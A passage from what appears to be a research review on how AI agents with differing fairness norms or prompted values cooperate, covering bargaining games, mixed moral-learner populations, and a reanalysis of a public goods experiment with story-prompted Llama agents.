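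A utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse agent scored 0.12. Replacing the utilitarian with an agent that accepts both fairness rules raises the score to 0.91, while replacing the inequity-averse agent raises it to 0.69. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common. Two flexible agents can still choose different plans at first, but if each then picks at random between two plans, they have a one-half chance of matching each round and need two more rounds on average.

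A flexible agent, meaning one that accepts both rules, has the disadvantage that it ends up following the inequity-averse rule whenever its partner accepts only that rule. In the two-plan game, a developer who knows that the other side's agent is flexible therefore does best to deploy a stubborn one. The table shows the payoffs for each combination if stubborn agents hold out for their own best plan and two flexible agents toss a coin.

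| | Second agent stubborn | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stubborn | 0 and 0 | 6 and 2 |
| First agent flexible | 3 and 3 | 4.5 and 2.5 |

Each developer wants to build a stubborn agent if the other developer's agent is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. The developers therefore face another bargaining problem, over how flexible to make their agents, before the agents meet.

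Better engineering cannot fully remove this trade-off. Suppose the first agent's policy is part of a utilitarian equilibrium and the second's is part of an egalitarian one. The first agent cannot earn more than 3 points per round. If it could, a member of the egalitarian pair would gain by switching to the first agent's policy, so that pair would not be in equilibrium. For the same reason, the second agent cannot earn more than 2. In the repeated two-plan game, these limits mean that the agents must mismatch in at least a quarter of the rounds. An agent that does better than this against a partner with a different norm has to give up some of its protection against exploitation.

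### Populations of mixed moral learners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied larger groups with more kinds of values. Their 16 reinforcement-learning agents repeatedly chose partners and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with them. In this game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

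Selfish agents learned from these payoffs, and the other eight types learned from a moral reward instead. Four types were pro-social:

- Utilitarian agents were rewarded for the pair's total payoff.
- Deontological agents, which follow a rule, lost 5 points if they defected against a partner that had cooperated in its previous game.
- Equality agents were rewarded for equal payoffs.
- Kindness agents were rewarded for cooperating with anyone.

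The remaining four types were anti-social counterparts of these, such as aggressive agents, which were rewarded for defecting against anyone. Every population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other types.

Cooperation reached about 70% in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, but about 60% in those with a deontological majority, even though the deontological agents themselves learned to cooperate almost all the time. At the start of each episode, every agent saw what the others had last done and picked a partner. The deontological agents mostly picked anti-social partners, who repeatedly defected against them, which lowered the overall rate.

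The deontological agents' rule penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest way to keep it was to play with defectors. Agents also acted at random a small fraction of the time, so even a committed cooperator would sometimes defect by accident, which broke the rule if its partner had cooperated. Deontological agents had the lowest game earnings of any type, but they often did well by their own standard, receiving high moral rewards.

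In the network models of the previous section, partner choice protected cooperators because they linked mostly to one another. Here, the agents looked for whatever satisfied their own rule, and partner choice helped exploiters find agents to exploit.

The equality agents also show a gap between a principle and its wording. Two defectors earn 1 point each, which is equal, so these agents never learned to cooperate fully. An egalitarian rule that seeks the best result for the worse-off player would have favoured mutual cooperation, at 3 points each. Yet equality agents drew the most cooperation from the lone selfish agent, which cooperated nearly 40% of the time among them and mostly defected elsewhere.

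Tennant and colleagues ran no uniform populations, so their results cannot show how mixed populations compare with uniform ones. Every group also included selfish and anti-social agents. The experiment therefore shows how well different cooperative principles work among such agents, while Stastny and colleagues tested a clash between two cooperative principles on its own.

### Tests on language-model agents

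Experiments with language models from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing such a clash, but don't quite do so. Most vary how selfish the agents are. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language models repeatedly played a version of the concert game. They mostly coordinated, but coordination dropped sharply when the prompts gave them selfish personalities.

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two Gemma3-12B agents divide road space between self-driving and human-driven cars. Each agent was either aggressive, seeking the largest share for its own side, or fair, considering the needs of both. The agents agreed within five rounds in 69.4% of 1,080 trials, and generally more often when at least one was fair. All the failed trials, but only 2.7% of the successful ones, included an escalation in which one agent pressed or dismissed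 the other, which responded by raising its demand.

Agreement was less common when the two kinds of car were equally dense on the road, even though an even split is the obvious solution there and theory suggests that symmetric problems should be easy. But the fair agents in this experiment all had the same instruction, so their failures to agree do not show what happens when two ideas of fairness conflict.

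*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) had two agents debate for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent had documents on an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, egalitarianism or care ethics. The other had no such guidance or was biased towards certain demographic groups. Mixing sometimes helped, because the final allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. However, agents did not consistently follow the theory they were given, and the study never paired two agents with different theories.

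Some evidence suggests that language models could disagree about fairness without being told to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents asked to maximise their own earnings over several rounds drifted towards maximising the group's total, often citing fairness. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of these rounds had a suboptimal outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced equal splits most often, at 15.9%, and GPT-5 Mini least often, at 10.7%. These two rules, maximising the total and splitting equally, clash in the two-plan game. But the evidence for each comes from a different experiment, and neither experiment shows two agents holding firmly to opposite rules.

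A direct test would also need different models, not just one model with two prompts. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that copies of one model with different values in their prompts tended towards artificial consensus, and that using a different model for each value significantly reduced this. A single-model experiment could therefore understate how serious normative disagreement would be between agents from different companies. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most of the offers they received. Agents that behave this way would rarely deadlock, but a stubborn partner could easily exploit them.

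### Agreeing on a procedure, a fallback or a range of norms

Agents that cannot agree on an outcome may still agree on how to choose one. A coin toss between X and Y gives one agent 4.5 points on average and the other 2.5, for a total of 7, which equals the composition baseline. Neither agent is certain to get its favourite plan, but both do better than with a mismatch.

Agreement is easier still if the agents choose a plan before they know their roles. Suppose they will play many rounds, and chance decides who is first in each one. Plan X then gives each agent an average of 4 points per round, and plan Y gives 3. An egalitarian agent that compares average points will now choose X, as the utilitarian does, but one that wants equal points in every round will not.

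Discussion beforehand can help agents find a procedure. In *DPBench* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick up shared resources simultaneously, and they deadlocked in 90% of runs. Three rounds of discussion beforehand reduced the deadlock rate to zero, but a single exchange of messages just before they acted made no significant difference. These agents needed to coordinate but didn't disagree about fairness, so the same discussion might help less when one agent is utilitarian and the other is egalitarian.

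*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that structured protocols raised the success rate of negotiations to 100%. It also tested an auction designed so that no bidder gains by bidding dishonestly. One model bid almost exactly as theory predicts, while the other's bids barely matched the prediction. A procedure that is fair in principle may therefore favour whichever agent understands it better.

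Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate about which principles to use. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) pursues a similar idea by training language models on invented dilemmas in which values conflict. Other language models judge whether the agents have agreed and assign the rewards, so the training may also teach agents to share the judges' assumptions.

A fallback limits what agents lose when they fail to agree. If each agent received 1 point after a mismatch, the mixed pair would earn 2 points in total instead of nothing, and both agents would still prefer either plan to the fallback. If each received 3, the egalitarian would have no reason to compromise. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, failure to agree led to a division in proportion to traffic density, but the delay reduced its value by about a third.

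A veto with a fallback payoff protects each party from a bad deal, but good deals may never be proposed. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represent a different group, with instructions to get that group the best payoff. One copy made a single offer, and any "no" vote gave all three groups their fallback payoffs. The voters accepted all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and they always voted no when their own group stood to lose. But the proposer made a mutually beneficial offer in only 6 of 60 games. When it also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, it made such an offer in 31 games, about as many as a random choice would have produced.

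A fallback can also leave each side's bargaining position unchanged. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first compute what would happen if they all acted by default. If they all accept the same improvement on that outcome, they switch to it. Otherwise, each keeps to its default. Two agents that would have ended up fining each other could agree this way to skip the fines while still disagreeing about X and Y. Neither has to concede anything about X or Y, so a stubborn partner has no new concession to exploit.

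Developers could also publish the range of norms that their agents accept. These lists would only need to overlap, so developers would not have to agree on one set of values. Suppose there are six reasonable norms and each developer picks some of them at random. If two agents accept one norm each, there is a 17% chance that it is the same one. The chance of having at least one norm in common rises to 60% if they accept two each, and to 95% if they accept three each. Real developers would not choose at random, and those in the same industry or country might choose similar norms that differ from everyone else's.

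A published range of norms also limits exploitation, because a flexible agent can refuse any demand that no norm on its list supports. In the two-plan game, if the first agent accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule, it may have to settle for 3 points instead of 6, but it need not accept a plan that gives it 1 and its partner 4. A longer list reduces deadlocks but lets a partner demand more by choosing the norm that suits it best.

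## The experiment with shared and different stories

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* that people can cooperate in very large groups because they believe in the same stories. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann and colleagues used this hypothesis to test whether a shared story would also lead language-model agents to cooperate. They found that stories about teamwork raised contributions when every agent in a group had the same one. They concluded that giving the agents different stories reverses the effect and lets self-interested agents prevail.

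The second conclusion is based on what individual agents earned. If it is right, it is direct evidence that mixing harms cooperation, but the earnings in the paper's table imply that the mixed groups contributed as much in total as we would expect from their members' behaviour in uniform groups.

### The stories and the game

Each agent received the rules of the public goods game, a statement that its behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother read to it every night, and a summary of the story. Eight of the stories were about cooperation. Four other prompts were controls: no instruction, a short instruction to maximise its own reward, and two nonsense stories.

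The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They played for five rounds, chose their contributions independently, and could not message one another. After each round they learned the group's total contribution and their own payoff. For each of the twelve prompts, Großmann and colleagues ran 100 games each with groups of 4, 16 and 32, giving every agent the same prompt. They then ran 400 games in groups of four where each agent had a story picked at random. A later version, which they presented at a conference in October 2025, adds games with several overlapping pools.

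This design leaves out part of Harari's idea. People who share a religion or a national history usually know that others share it, which is why they can trust strangers. In the procedure that Großmann and colleagues describe, agents are not told which story the others have heard. An agent with the turnip story therefore begins a uniform game and a mixed game with the same information, and its first contribution should on average be the same in both. Sharing a story can only have an effect from the second round on, as agents react to what the group gave. To test Harari's hypothesis more directly, an experimenter could give every agent the same story and tell only half of the groups that everyone has it.

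### One story for the whole group

The table shows the average collaboration score for each prompt in uniform groups.

| Prompt | Main theme | 4 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OldManSons | Strength through family unity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Turnip | Every contribution matters | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Spoons | Mutual aid through sharing | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Teamwork | Combining strengths | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
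| Musketeers | Unity through alliance | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Peacemaker | Unity through dialogue | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Soup | Pooling resources | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| nsPlumber | Nonsense story | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Odyssey | Wisdom and alliances | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| nsCarrot | Nonsense story | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| No instruction | None | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Self-interest | Maximise own reward | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

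In groups of four, the eight cooperation stories average 0.86 and the four controls average 0.60. The best story and the self-interest instruction differ by far more than results vary from game to game, so the prompts clearly changed what the agents did.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the cooperative message. The two nonsense stories are not about teamwork, but they average 0.69, well above the 0.55 for agents with no instruction. This increase is nearly half of the one seen with a typical cooperation story. Possibly any bedtime story from a mother makes the model play a gentler character. The nonsense stories may also have had some moral of their own, since the later version gives their themes as curiosity and self-reward for one and creative problem solving for the other. The Odyssey story, which has a cooperative theme, did no better at any group size than the plumber story,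 which is one of the nonsense stories.

The self-interest result is odd too, because agents told to be selfish still gave about half of their tokens. Either they gave to get something in return, or they failed to infer what the instruction implied. Their score therefore measures how this model behaves under that instruction, and a more calculating player would probably have given less.

Larger groups cooperated about as well as small ones. The cooperation stories average 0.92 in groups of 16 and 0.90 in groups of 32. This is surprising because, with the multiplier fixed, agents in larger groups had a stronger incentive to keep their tokens. Großmann and colleagues suggest that the result challenges the usual view that cooperation breaks down as groups grow. But the same result would appear if the agents were following the tone of the story and largely ignoring the payoffs. In that case, it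 is weak evidence of how agents that do respond to incentives would behave in a large group.

### Different stories in one group

In the mixed groups, agents with the self-interest instruction earned the most, 90.87 tokens over the five rounds, and agents with the OldManSons story earned the least, 63.61. The ranking of the prompts by earnings is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by collaboration score in the uniform groups. Großmann and colleagues report this reversal and add that collaboration declines when the stories differ.

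However, the two rankings measure different things. The lowest contributor in a group always earns the most, so a prompt that makes agents generous will rank high by contributions but low by earnings from mixed groups, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

We can put both conditions on the same scale by converting scores into earnings. The paper does not make this conversion, and the calculations that follow are based on its published averages. Over five rounds, the average payoff per agent is

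average payoff = 50 + 25 × collaboration score

A uniform group with the OldManSons story scores 0.96, so its members earn 74 tokens each. A uniform group with the self-interest instruction scores 0.48, so its members earn 62. The next table compares these converted payoffs with the payoffs in mixed groups.

| Prompt | Payoff among own kind | Payoff in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 62.0 | 90.9 |
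| No instruction | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| Nonsense stories (average of two) | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Cooperation stories (average of eight) | 71.6 | 66.1 |
| All twelve prompts | 69.4 | 69.4 |

As the last row shows, the twelve payoffs from the mixed groups average 69.36 tokens, which implies a collaboration score of 0.774. The twelve uniform groups average 0.776, which is the composition baseline if each prompt came up equally often in the mixed games. The difference is much smaller than the sampling error, so mixing the stories did not detectably reduce collaboration on average.

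The mixed groups cooperated less than groups made up only of agents with cooperation stories, which averaged 0.86. The lower score reflects the makeup of the mixed groups: one-third of their prompts were controls, and agents with control prompts also contribute less in uniform groups.

Mixing changed who earned more. Compared with playing in a uniform group, the typical agent with a cooperation story earned 5.5 fewer tokens, and an agent with the self-interest instruction earned 29 more. Even so, agents with the OldManSons story ended up with more than the 50 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed.

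Most of this change in earnings would have happened without any change in behaviour. If every agent in the mixed groups had contributed as it did among its own kind, the self-interested agents would have earned about 79 or 80 tokens, depending on how Großmann and colleagues drew the stories, and the OldManSons agents about 63 or 64. This alone would have reversed the order. The OldManSons agents in fact earned almost exactly this amount, while the self-interested agents earned about 11 tokens more than they would have without a change in behaviour.

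### How much the self-interested agents gave

Those extra 11 tokens suggest that the self-interested agents behaved differently in mixed groups. The paper does not report contributions by prompt for these groups, but we can estimate them from the payoffs. An agent's payoff over five rounds is

payoff = 50 − 31.25 × own contribution + 56.25 × average contribution of the other three

where contributions are fractions of the maximum. An agent that gives all 50 of its tokens gets 18.75 back from the pool and so loses 31.25. If the other three give everything, they add 56.25 to its payoff.

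The estimate of how much the self-interested agent gave depends on how much the other three gave, which depends on how the stories were drawn. If two agents in a group could receive the same story, the other three gave 77.4% of their tokens on average, and the self-interested agent's payoff of 90.87 implies that it gave about 9%. If all four stories had to differ, none of the other three had the self-interest instruction, so they gave slightly more, about 83%, and the self-interested agent gave about 18%. The first version of the paper describes only a random assignment of stories, but the later version describes "randomly sampled distinct stories", which favours the 18% estimate.

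| Prompt | Contribution among own kind | In mixed groups, if prompts could repeat | In mixed groups, if they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 48% | 9% | 18% |
| No instruction | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Nonsense stories | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| Cooperation stories | 86% | 88% | 86% |
| All twelve prompts | 78% | 77% | 77% |

On either estimate, the self-interested agents gave much less among generous partners than among agents like themselves. Conditional cooperators would have given more among generous partners. Perhaps the self-interested agents saw that the pool was full whatever they did, and learned that they could rely on the others' contributions.

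The agents with cooperation stories gave about as much as before. The agents with no instruction or a nonsense story gave somewhat more, perhaps because they saw others giving a lot. Their increases were small, but these agents far outnumbered the self-interested ones, so the increases made up for what the self-interested agents held back.

The estimates assume that agents gave the same amount whether or not one of their partners was self-interested. If partners gave less in response, the self-interested agents must have given even less than 9% or 18% to earn what they did. But their partners must still have contributed at a high rate, however the stories were drawn, because even an agent that gave nothing would have needed its partners to give 73% of their maximum on average to earn 90.87 tokens.

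Some groups can cooperate less even when the average effect is zero. If no prompt could repeat, one group in three contained a self-interested agent. By the same estimates, these groups scored about 0.67 against a composition baseline of 0.72, and the other groups scored about 0.83 against a baseline of 0.80. A self-interested agent may therefore have lowered its group's cooperation by more than expected from its usual contribution among its own kind. This was probably mainly because it gave less than usual, since its partners seem to have given as much as they usually did.

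### One agent that always gives nothing

When Großmann and colleagues replaced the fourth agent in uniform groups with a scripted refuser, the other three clearly gave less. The table shows only those three agents' scores.

| Prompt of the three agents | Score with a fourth agent of the same kind | Score with a scripted refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Spoons | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Turnip | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| OldManSons | 0.96 | 0.61 |
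| Soup | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Peacemaker | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Musketeers | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Teamwork | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Odyssey | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Nonsense stories (average of two) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| No instruction | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Self-interest | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The average for the eight cooperation stories fell from 0.86 to 0.61, which is an interaction effect. For the whole group of four, including the refuser's zeros, the composition baseline is 0.65 and the actual score is 0.45, an effect of about −0.19.

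Agents with cooperation stories still gave 70% of their usual amount, whereas players who simply match the average of the others would give 52%. The agents may each have responded only in part, or some may have responded while others kept giving.

The refuser also removed most of the advantage of a cooperative story. The cooperation stories scored 0.26 more than the controls on average without a refuser, but only 0.06 more with one. Großmann and colleagues write that the ranking of the stories stays broadly the same, but some stories changed rank considerably. The Teamwork story was among the best in ordinary groups but fell below both nonsense stories when one player refused. An experimenter who tests stories only in fully cooperative groups could therefore pick one that fails when one free rider joins.

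A scripted refuser lowered contributions much more than a self-interested agent in a mixed group did, and it is not obvious why. The eleven prompts other than self-interest averaged 0.59 with the refuser, while the partners of self-interested agents in mixed groups gave at least 0.73. The self-interested agents may have given a little, especially in the first round, and agents may react more strongly to a total that is low from the start. The refuser's three partners also all had the same story. If that story made them sensitive to others' contributions, each would have cut back after seeing the others do so. In a mixed group, an agent with a different story might have kept giving and slowed the decline.

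Contributions from each round could help distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, partners of a self-interested agent should reduce their contributions more in games where it gave nothing at the start. If the second is right, the decline should be slower in groups with more varied stories, even when the refuser is the same. An experimenter could test the second explanation directly by adding the scripted refuser to mixed groups of three.

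### Games with overlapping pools

In the later version, Großmann and colleagues had four agents each divide their tokens between a global pool shared by all four and a local pool shared with one other agent. Each game lasted ten rounds. They ran ten games for each prompt in uniform groups and 100 games in mixed groups.

Every pool had a multiplier of 1.5, so each token contributed raised the group's total by half a token, whichever pool it went to. The giver got back 0.75 of a token from the local pool but only 0.375 from the global one. Giving to the global pool instead of the local one therefore spread the benefit more widely and left the giver with less, without making the group as a whole any richer.

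Agents in uniform groups with cooperation stories contributed more overall and put most of their contributions into the global pool. In mixed groups, the self-interested agents again earned the most and put less than 30% into the global pool, while agents with most of the cooperation stories put in around 50%. Agents with cooperation stories earned about 132 to 135 tokens. They would have earned 100 if nobody had contributed and 150 if everyone had contributed everything, so the mixed groups still cooperated a lot.

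In a poster, the same team extends the experiment to groups of ten in several kinds of network, such as a ring of neighbouring pools and a hub with spokes, and describes cooperation as collapsing when the stories differ. That word is too strong for the published results with groups of four, where self-interested agents earned more than the others but the groups kept contributing. To show a collapse in the larger networks, the team would need to compare the total contributions of mixed groups with the average for uniform groups in the same network.

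The later version also concludes that the patterns persist across network sizes, but this applies only to uniform groups, which had up to 32 agents, because all the mixed groups had four. Free riders might matter less in a larger mixed group if they were rarer, or more if the other agents found it harder to see the effect of their own contributions.

### Story, wording and model

The cooperation stories are full of words about teamwork, sharing and unity, and the agents might respond to those words alone. Großmann and colleagues ran a preliminary test that kept the vocabulary but removed the narrative. The agents still cooperated, although the effect seemed weaker than with the full story. This suggests that the plot adds something, but the researchers say the result needs more rigorous checking.

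A separate simulation, in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), suggests that a few sentences can change how much agents contribute. Agents in a public goods game read sentences alluding either to unity or to proportionality, the idea that people should get out in proportion to what they put in. Those who read the unity sentences contributed about 65% of their tokens on average, and those who read the proportionality sentences about 30%. The difference faded over the rounds. Großmann and colleagues ran only five rounds in their main experiment and list the decay of the effect as a question for later work.

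Vocabulary does not fully explain which stories worked best. Soup is about pooling resources, which almost describes the game, yet it scored only 0.77, while OldManSons, which is about family unity, scored 0.96. Emotional tone does not explain the ranking either. OldManSons had the most negative tone of the eight stories, and it scored higher than Peacemaker, which had the most positive tone and scored 0.84. It is hard to tell which feature matters because there are only eight stories and they also differ in length, culture and style. Spoons, for example, was about three times as long as most of the others.

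We also don't know whether a story that works in this game would work elsewhere. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, gave agents an investigation task with the same actions and order of stages in three settings: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. They assigned each agent one of ten personalities and ran 1,890 sessions on three models, including Llama 3.1 70B. The setting explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as personality did. The agents read more documents in the computer setting and talked more to other characters in the medical one, even where this did not help them.

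Personalities that had similar effects across settings usually had descriptions that named a concrete action, such as learning through conversation. When Wang and colleagues replaced such words with more abstract ones in one of the most consistent personalities, its consistency fell by 95%. Their task did not involve cooperation, so the result is not evidence about contributions. But it suggests that a story about unity could lose much of its effect when the agent is managing server capacity instead of tokens, unless the story also makes clear what the agent should do.

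The game may be part of the problem, because public goods games are common in the text that models learn from. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of simulations with language models, asked six current models to infer the purpose of an experiment from its instructions. They succeeded in about nine out of ten cases for experiments on public goods and shared resources. A model that recognises the game may give the answer it associates with a textbook experiment. The audit mainly concerns claims about human behaviour, which Großmann and colleagues do not make. But recognition also matters for claims about AI agents, since an agent sharing a real resource may not connect the situation with a known game.

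Großmann and colleagues compared every pair of the twelve prompts, making 66 comparisons in each condition, and did not correct for the number of tests. Even if no prompts differed, about three comparisons per condition would look reliable by chance. This problem doesn't affect the large differences between the best stories and the controls, but it could affect the order of stories with similar scores.

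Second, the 100 games for each story show how consistently the model responds to that text, but not how it would respond to a new story on the same theme. A general claim about cooperation stories would rest on a sample of eight, which the team chose without a systematic method, and the comparison group includes only two nonsense stories. Running a few games with each of 100 different stories would better test whether narratives about cooperation work in general.

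All of the paper's results come from one model, which is now old. The team tried three settings for the randomness of the model's output and found stronger differences between stories at the higher settings, but they report detailed results only for the lowest. The poster names Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the first model, and lists replication on other models as future work. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes changing the format of the character description, the wording of the game and the way agents see past rounds, then checking whether the conclusion still holds. These checks would suit this experiment well.

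The last of these changes could considerably affect the size of the interaction effect. In the first version of the paper, agents learned only the group's total after each round, while the later version describes feedback on every relevant contribution. An agent that sees only a total of 30 out of 40 tokens cannot tell whether one partner gave nothing or all of them gave a bit less. If it sees each contribution, it can identify the free rider, and might then stop giving or overlook one bad partner.

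### The missing mixed group

Großmann and colleagues did not run an experiment in which every agent had a different cooperation story, and they leave this for future work. The agents in their mixed groups had different stories, but some had no cooperative story or were told to be selfish. Only a group in which all the agents had cooperation stories, each a different one, could show whether the difference between stories is harmful in itself.

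The composition baseline for such groups would be 0.86, the average score of the eight stories in uniform groups. A clearly lower score would support the idea that agents need a common story, while a score near 0.86 would suggest that different stories work too, as long as they all recommend contributing. The estimates above point towards a score near 0.86, since mixed groups without a self-interested agent seem to have scored slightly above their baseline. But those groups also included agents with nonsense stories or no instruction, so the estimates are only a rough guide.

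As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment or a run of this condition. Testing the condition may not require a new experiment, however, because some of the 400 random groups of four will have received only cooperation stories by chance. We would expect about 57 such groups if prompts could not repeat within a group, and about 79 if they could, although some of the 79 would include the same story twice. If the team kept the contributions from each game, it could compare these groups with the baseline. Scores within uniform groups vary little from game to game, so even 57 groups should be enough to detect a fall of 0.05.

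The same records would show how one self-interested agent affects three agents with different cooperation stories. About 45 games should have had this mix if prompts could not repeat. Comparing them with the scripted-refuser games, which had similar partners and a similar free rider, would show whether different stories protect a group or make it more fragile.

Even a clear result from this condition would cover only one kind of disagreement. The public goods game has one obvious way to cooperate, contributing more, and all eight stories point towards it. An agent given a story about family unity and an agent given one about sharing food have nothing to argue about. Their stories might lead to conflict in a game with several ways to cooperate, such as the choice between the two plans in the previous section. An agent given a story about how "every contribution matters" might want to reward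 those who gave most, while one given a story about mutual aid might want to give most to whoever has least.

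## Experiments that vary the share of selfish or dissenting agents

Großmann and colleagues drew their mixed groups at random, so their results show the average effect of mixing but not how the harm grows as selfish agents become more common. Other researchers have deliberately varied the share of selfish agents, which can show whether cooperation declines gradually or collapses once that share reaches a certain level.

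As selfish agents replace cooperative ones, the composition baseline falls in a straight line. If contributions stay above that line and then drop suddenly below it, the agents must be reacting to one another. A sudden drop in earnings is weaker evidence of such reactions, because in some games the rules alone can cause it.

### Public goods games with a growing selfish share

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words, under either a Collective or a Selfish prompt, and then turn them into code that played the games in place of the models. Running code takes little compute, so the researchers could test groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with many different shares of Collective agents. For each mix, they drew strategies at random 200 times and ran games of 20 rounds. All the strategies in a group came from the same model, so the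 groups were mixed only in their aims. After each round, the agents learned how many others had cooperated, but not which ones.

In this version of the public goods game, players contribute everything or nothing, and the multiplier is 2. Willis and colleagues measure welfare efficiency, which is the group's total earnings scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). In this game, welfare efficiency equals the collaboration score.

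Claude and GPT groups collapsed when around 40% of their agents had the Collective prompt. GPT groups with a Selfish majority earned almost the lowest possible total. If mixing had no effect, a group with 30% Collective agents would earn about 30% of what an all-Collective group earns, so mixing must have reduced cooperation in these groups.

Willis and colleagues publish the most typical strategy from each set, and GPT's two typical strategies show how such a collapse can happen. The Collective strategy contributes in the first round, and then keeps contributing as long as at least half of the group did so in the previous round. The Selfish strategy gives nothing at first, joins in once at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds running, and stops in the last round. The paper does not report how these two strategies do together, but their code determines the result. In a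 group of 64, replacing a single agent changes almost everything:

| Collective agents | Selfish agents | Composition baseline | Score | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.93 | +0.43 |
| 31 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.46 |

With 32 Collective agents, the Selfish agents start contributing in the third round. With 31, the Collective agents stop in the second round, and no agent contributes again. The interaction effect between the two strategies therefore changes from large and positive to large and negative when the number of Collective agents falls below the threshold of 32.

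The actual groups contained many different strategies, so one typical strategy can be a poor guide to how they behaved. Claude's groups collapsed at about the same share of Collective agents as GPT's, although a group made up only of Claude's typical Collective and Selfish strategies would slowly rebuild cooperation even if only a fifth of its members were Collective. This is because the typical Collective strategy still contributes a quarter of the time when almost nobody else does, and the typical Selfish strategy contributes about as often as the others did in the previous round. Willis and colleagues suggest that most Collective strategies from both models keep cooperating as long as a significant minority of the others do, but they call their evidence for this weak.

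Gemini's groups did well even when every agent had the Selfish prompt. Many of Gemini's Selfish strategies contribute in the first round, which gives the others a reason to continue, so a "100% Selfish" group of Gemini agents is not a group of free riders. The cooperation rate given for these strategies in the first section is only 14% because it covers every possible history of a seven-round game. Three-quarters of those histories lead to a decision in the last round, when nearly all Selfish strategies defect. In earlier rounds, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more often than those of the other two models.

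### Sudden declines caused by the rules

In the collective-risk game that Willis and colleagues used, every player receives 2 points if at least half of the group cooperates, and each player who does not cooperate keeps 1 point. The total earnings of 64 players in one round depend on how many cooperate:

| Players who cooperate | Total earnings | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 0.75 |
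| 32 | 160 | 1 |
| 31 | 33 | 0 |
| 0 | 64 | 0.24 |

The group does best when exactly half of its members cooperate, because further contributions are wasted. All three models therefore did best when about half of the agents were Collective. Claude's groups reached high welfare with about 40% Collective agents, GPT's with 45% and Gemini's with 50%. Some of Claude's Selfish agents must also have cooperated, because 40% of the group is not enough to reach the threshold.

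A mixed group can thus earn more than either uniform group without any interaction effect. If Collective agents always cooperate and Selfish agents never do, an even mix meets the target exactly, while all-Collective groups waste half their contributions. If one more agent becomes Selfish, the group falls from the best possible outcome to the worst, although no other agent changes its behaviour.

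The common-pool game has a threshold of a different kind. Suppose a fixed share c of the players always shows restraint, and the rest always extract intensively. The stock then settles, as a fraction of its ceiling, at

long-run stock = 3/c − 2/c²

as long as c is above two-thirds. At or below two-thirds, regrowth cannot keep up with extraction, and the stock dwindles to nothing. This follows from the regrowth rule and does not require any agent to react to the others.

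| Share showing restraint | Long-run stock | Harvest compared with full restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 20% | 27% |
| 67% or less | 0% | 0% |

The group loses little when the first tenth of players become greedy, but far more when later players do. Researchers who measured only the harvest could easily mistake this pattern for the breakdown of a norm.

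The strategies that the models wrote react mostly to how much of the stock is left. Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size, but their groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of prompts, but its all-Collective groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare. A large group can therefore do badly even with no selfish agents if its supposedly cooperative agents show too little restraint. In this game, Gemini's Collective strategies showed restraint in only 33% of the situations that Willis and colleagues tested, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

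### When users copy whoever earns more

So far the share of selfish agents has been fixed by the experimenter. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could change their assistants. Each user had one of six combinations, made up of one of the three models and either a Collective or a Selfish prompt. In every generation, each assistant played at least four games in random groups, and each user then compared payoffs with one other user chosen at random. The user copied the other's combination with probability

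1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

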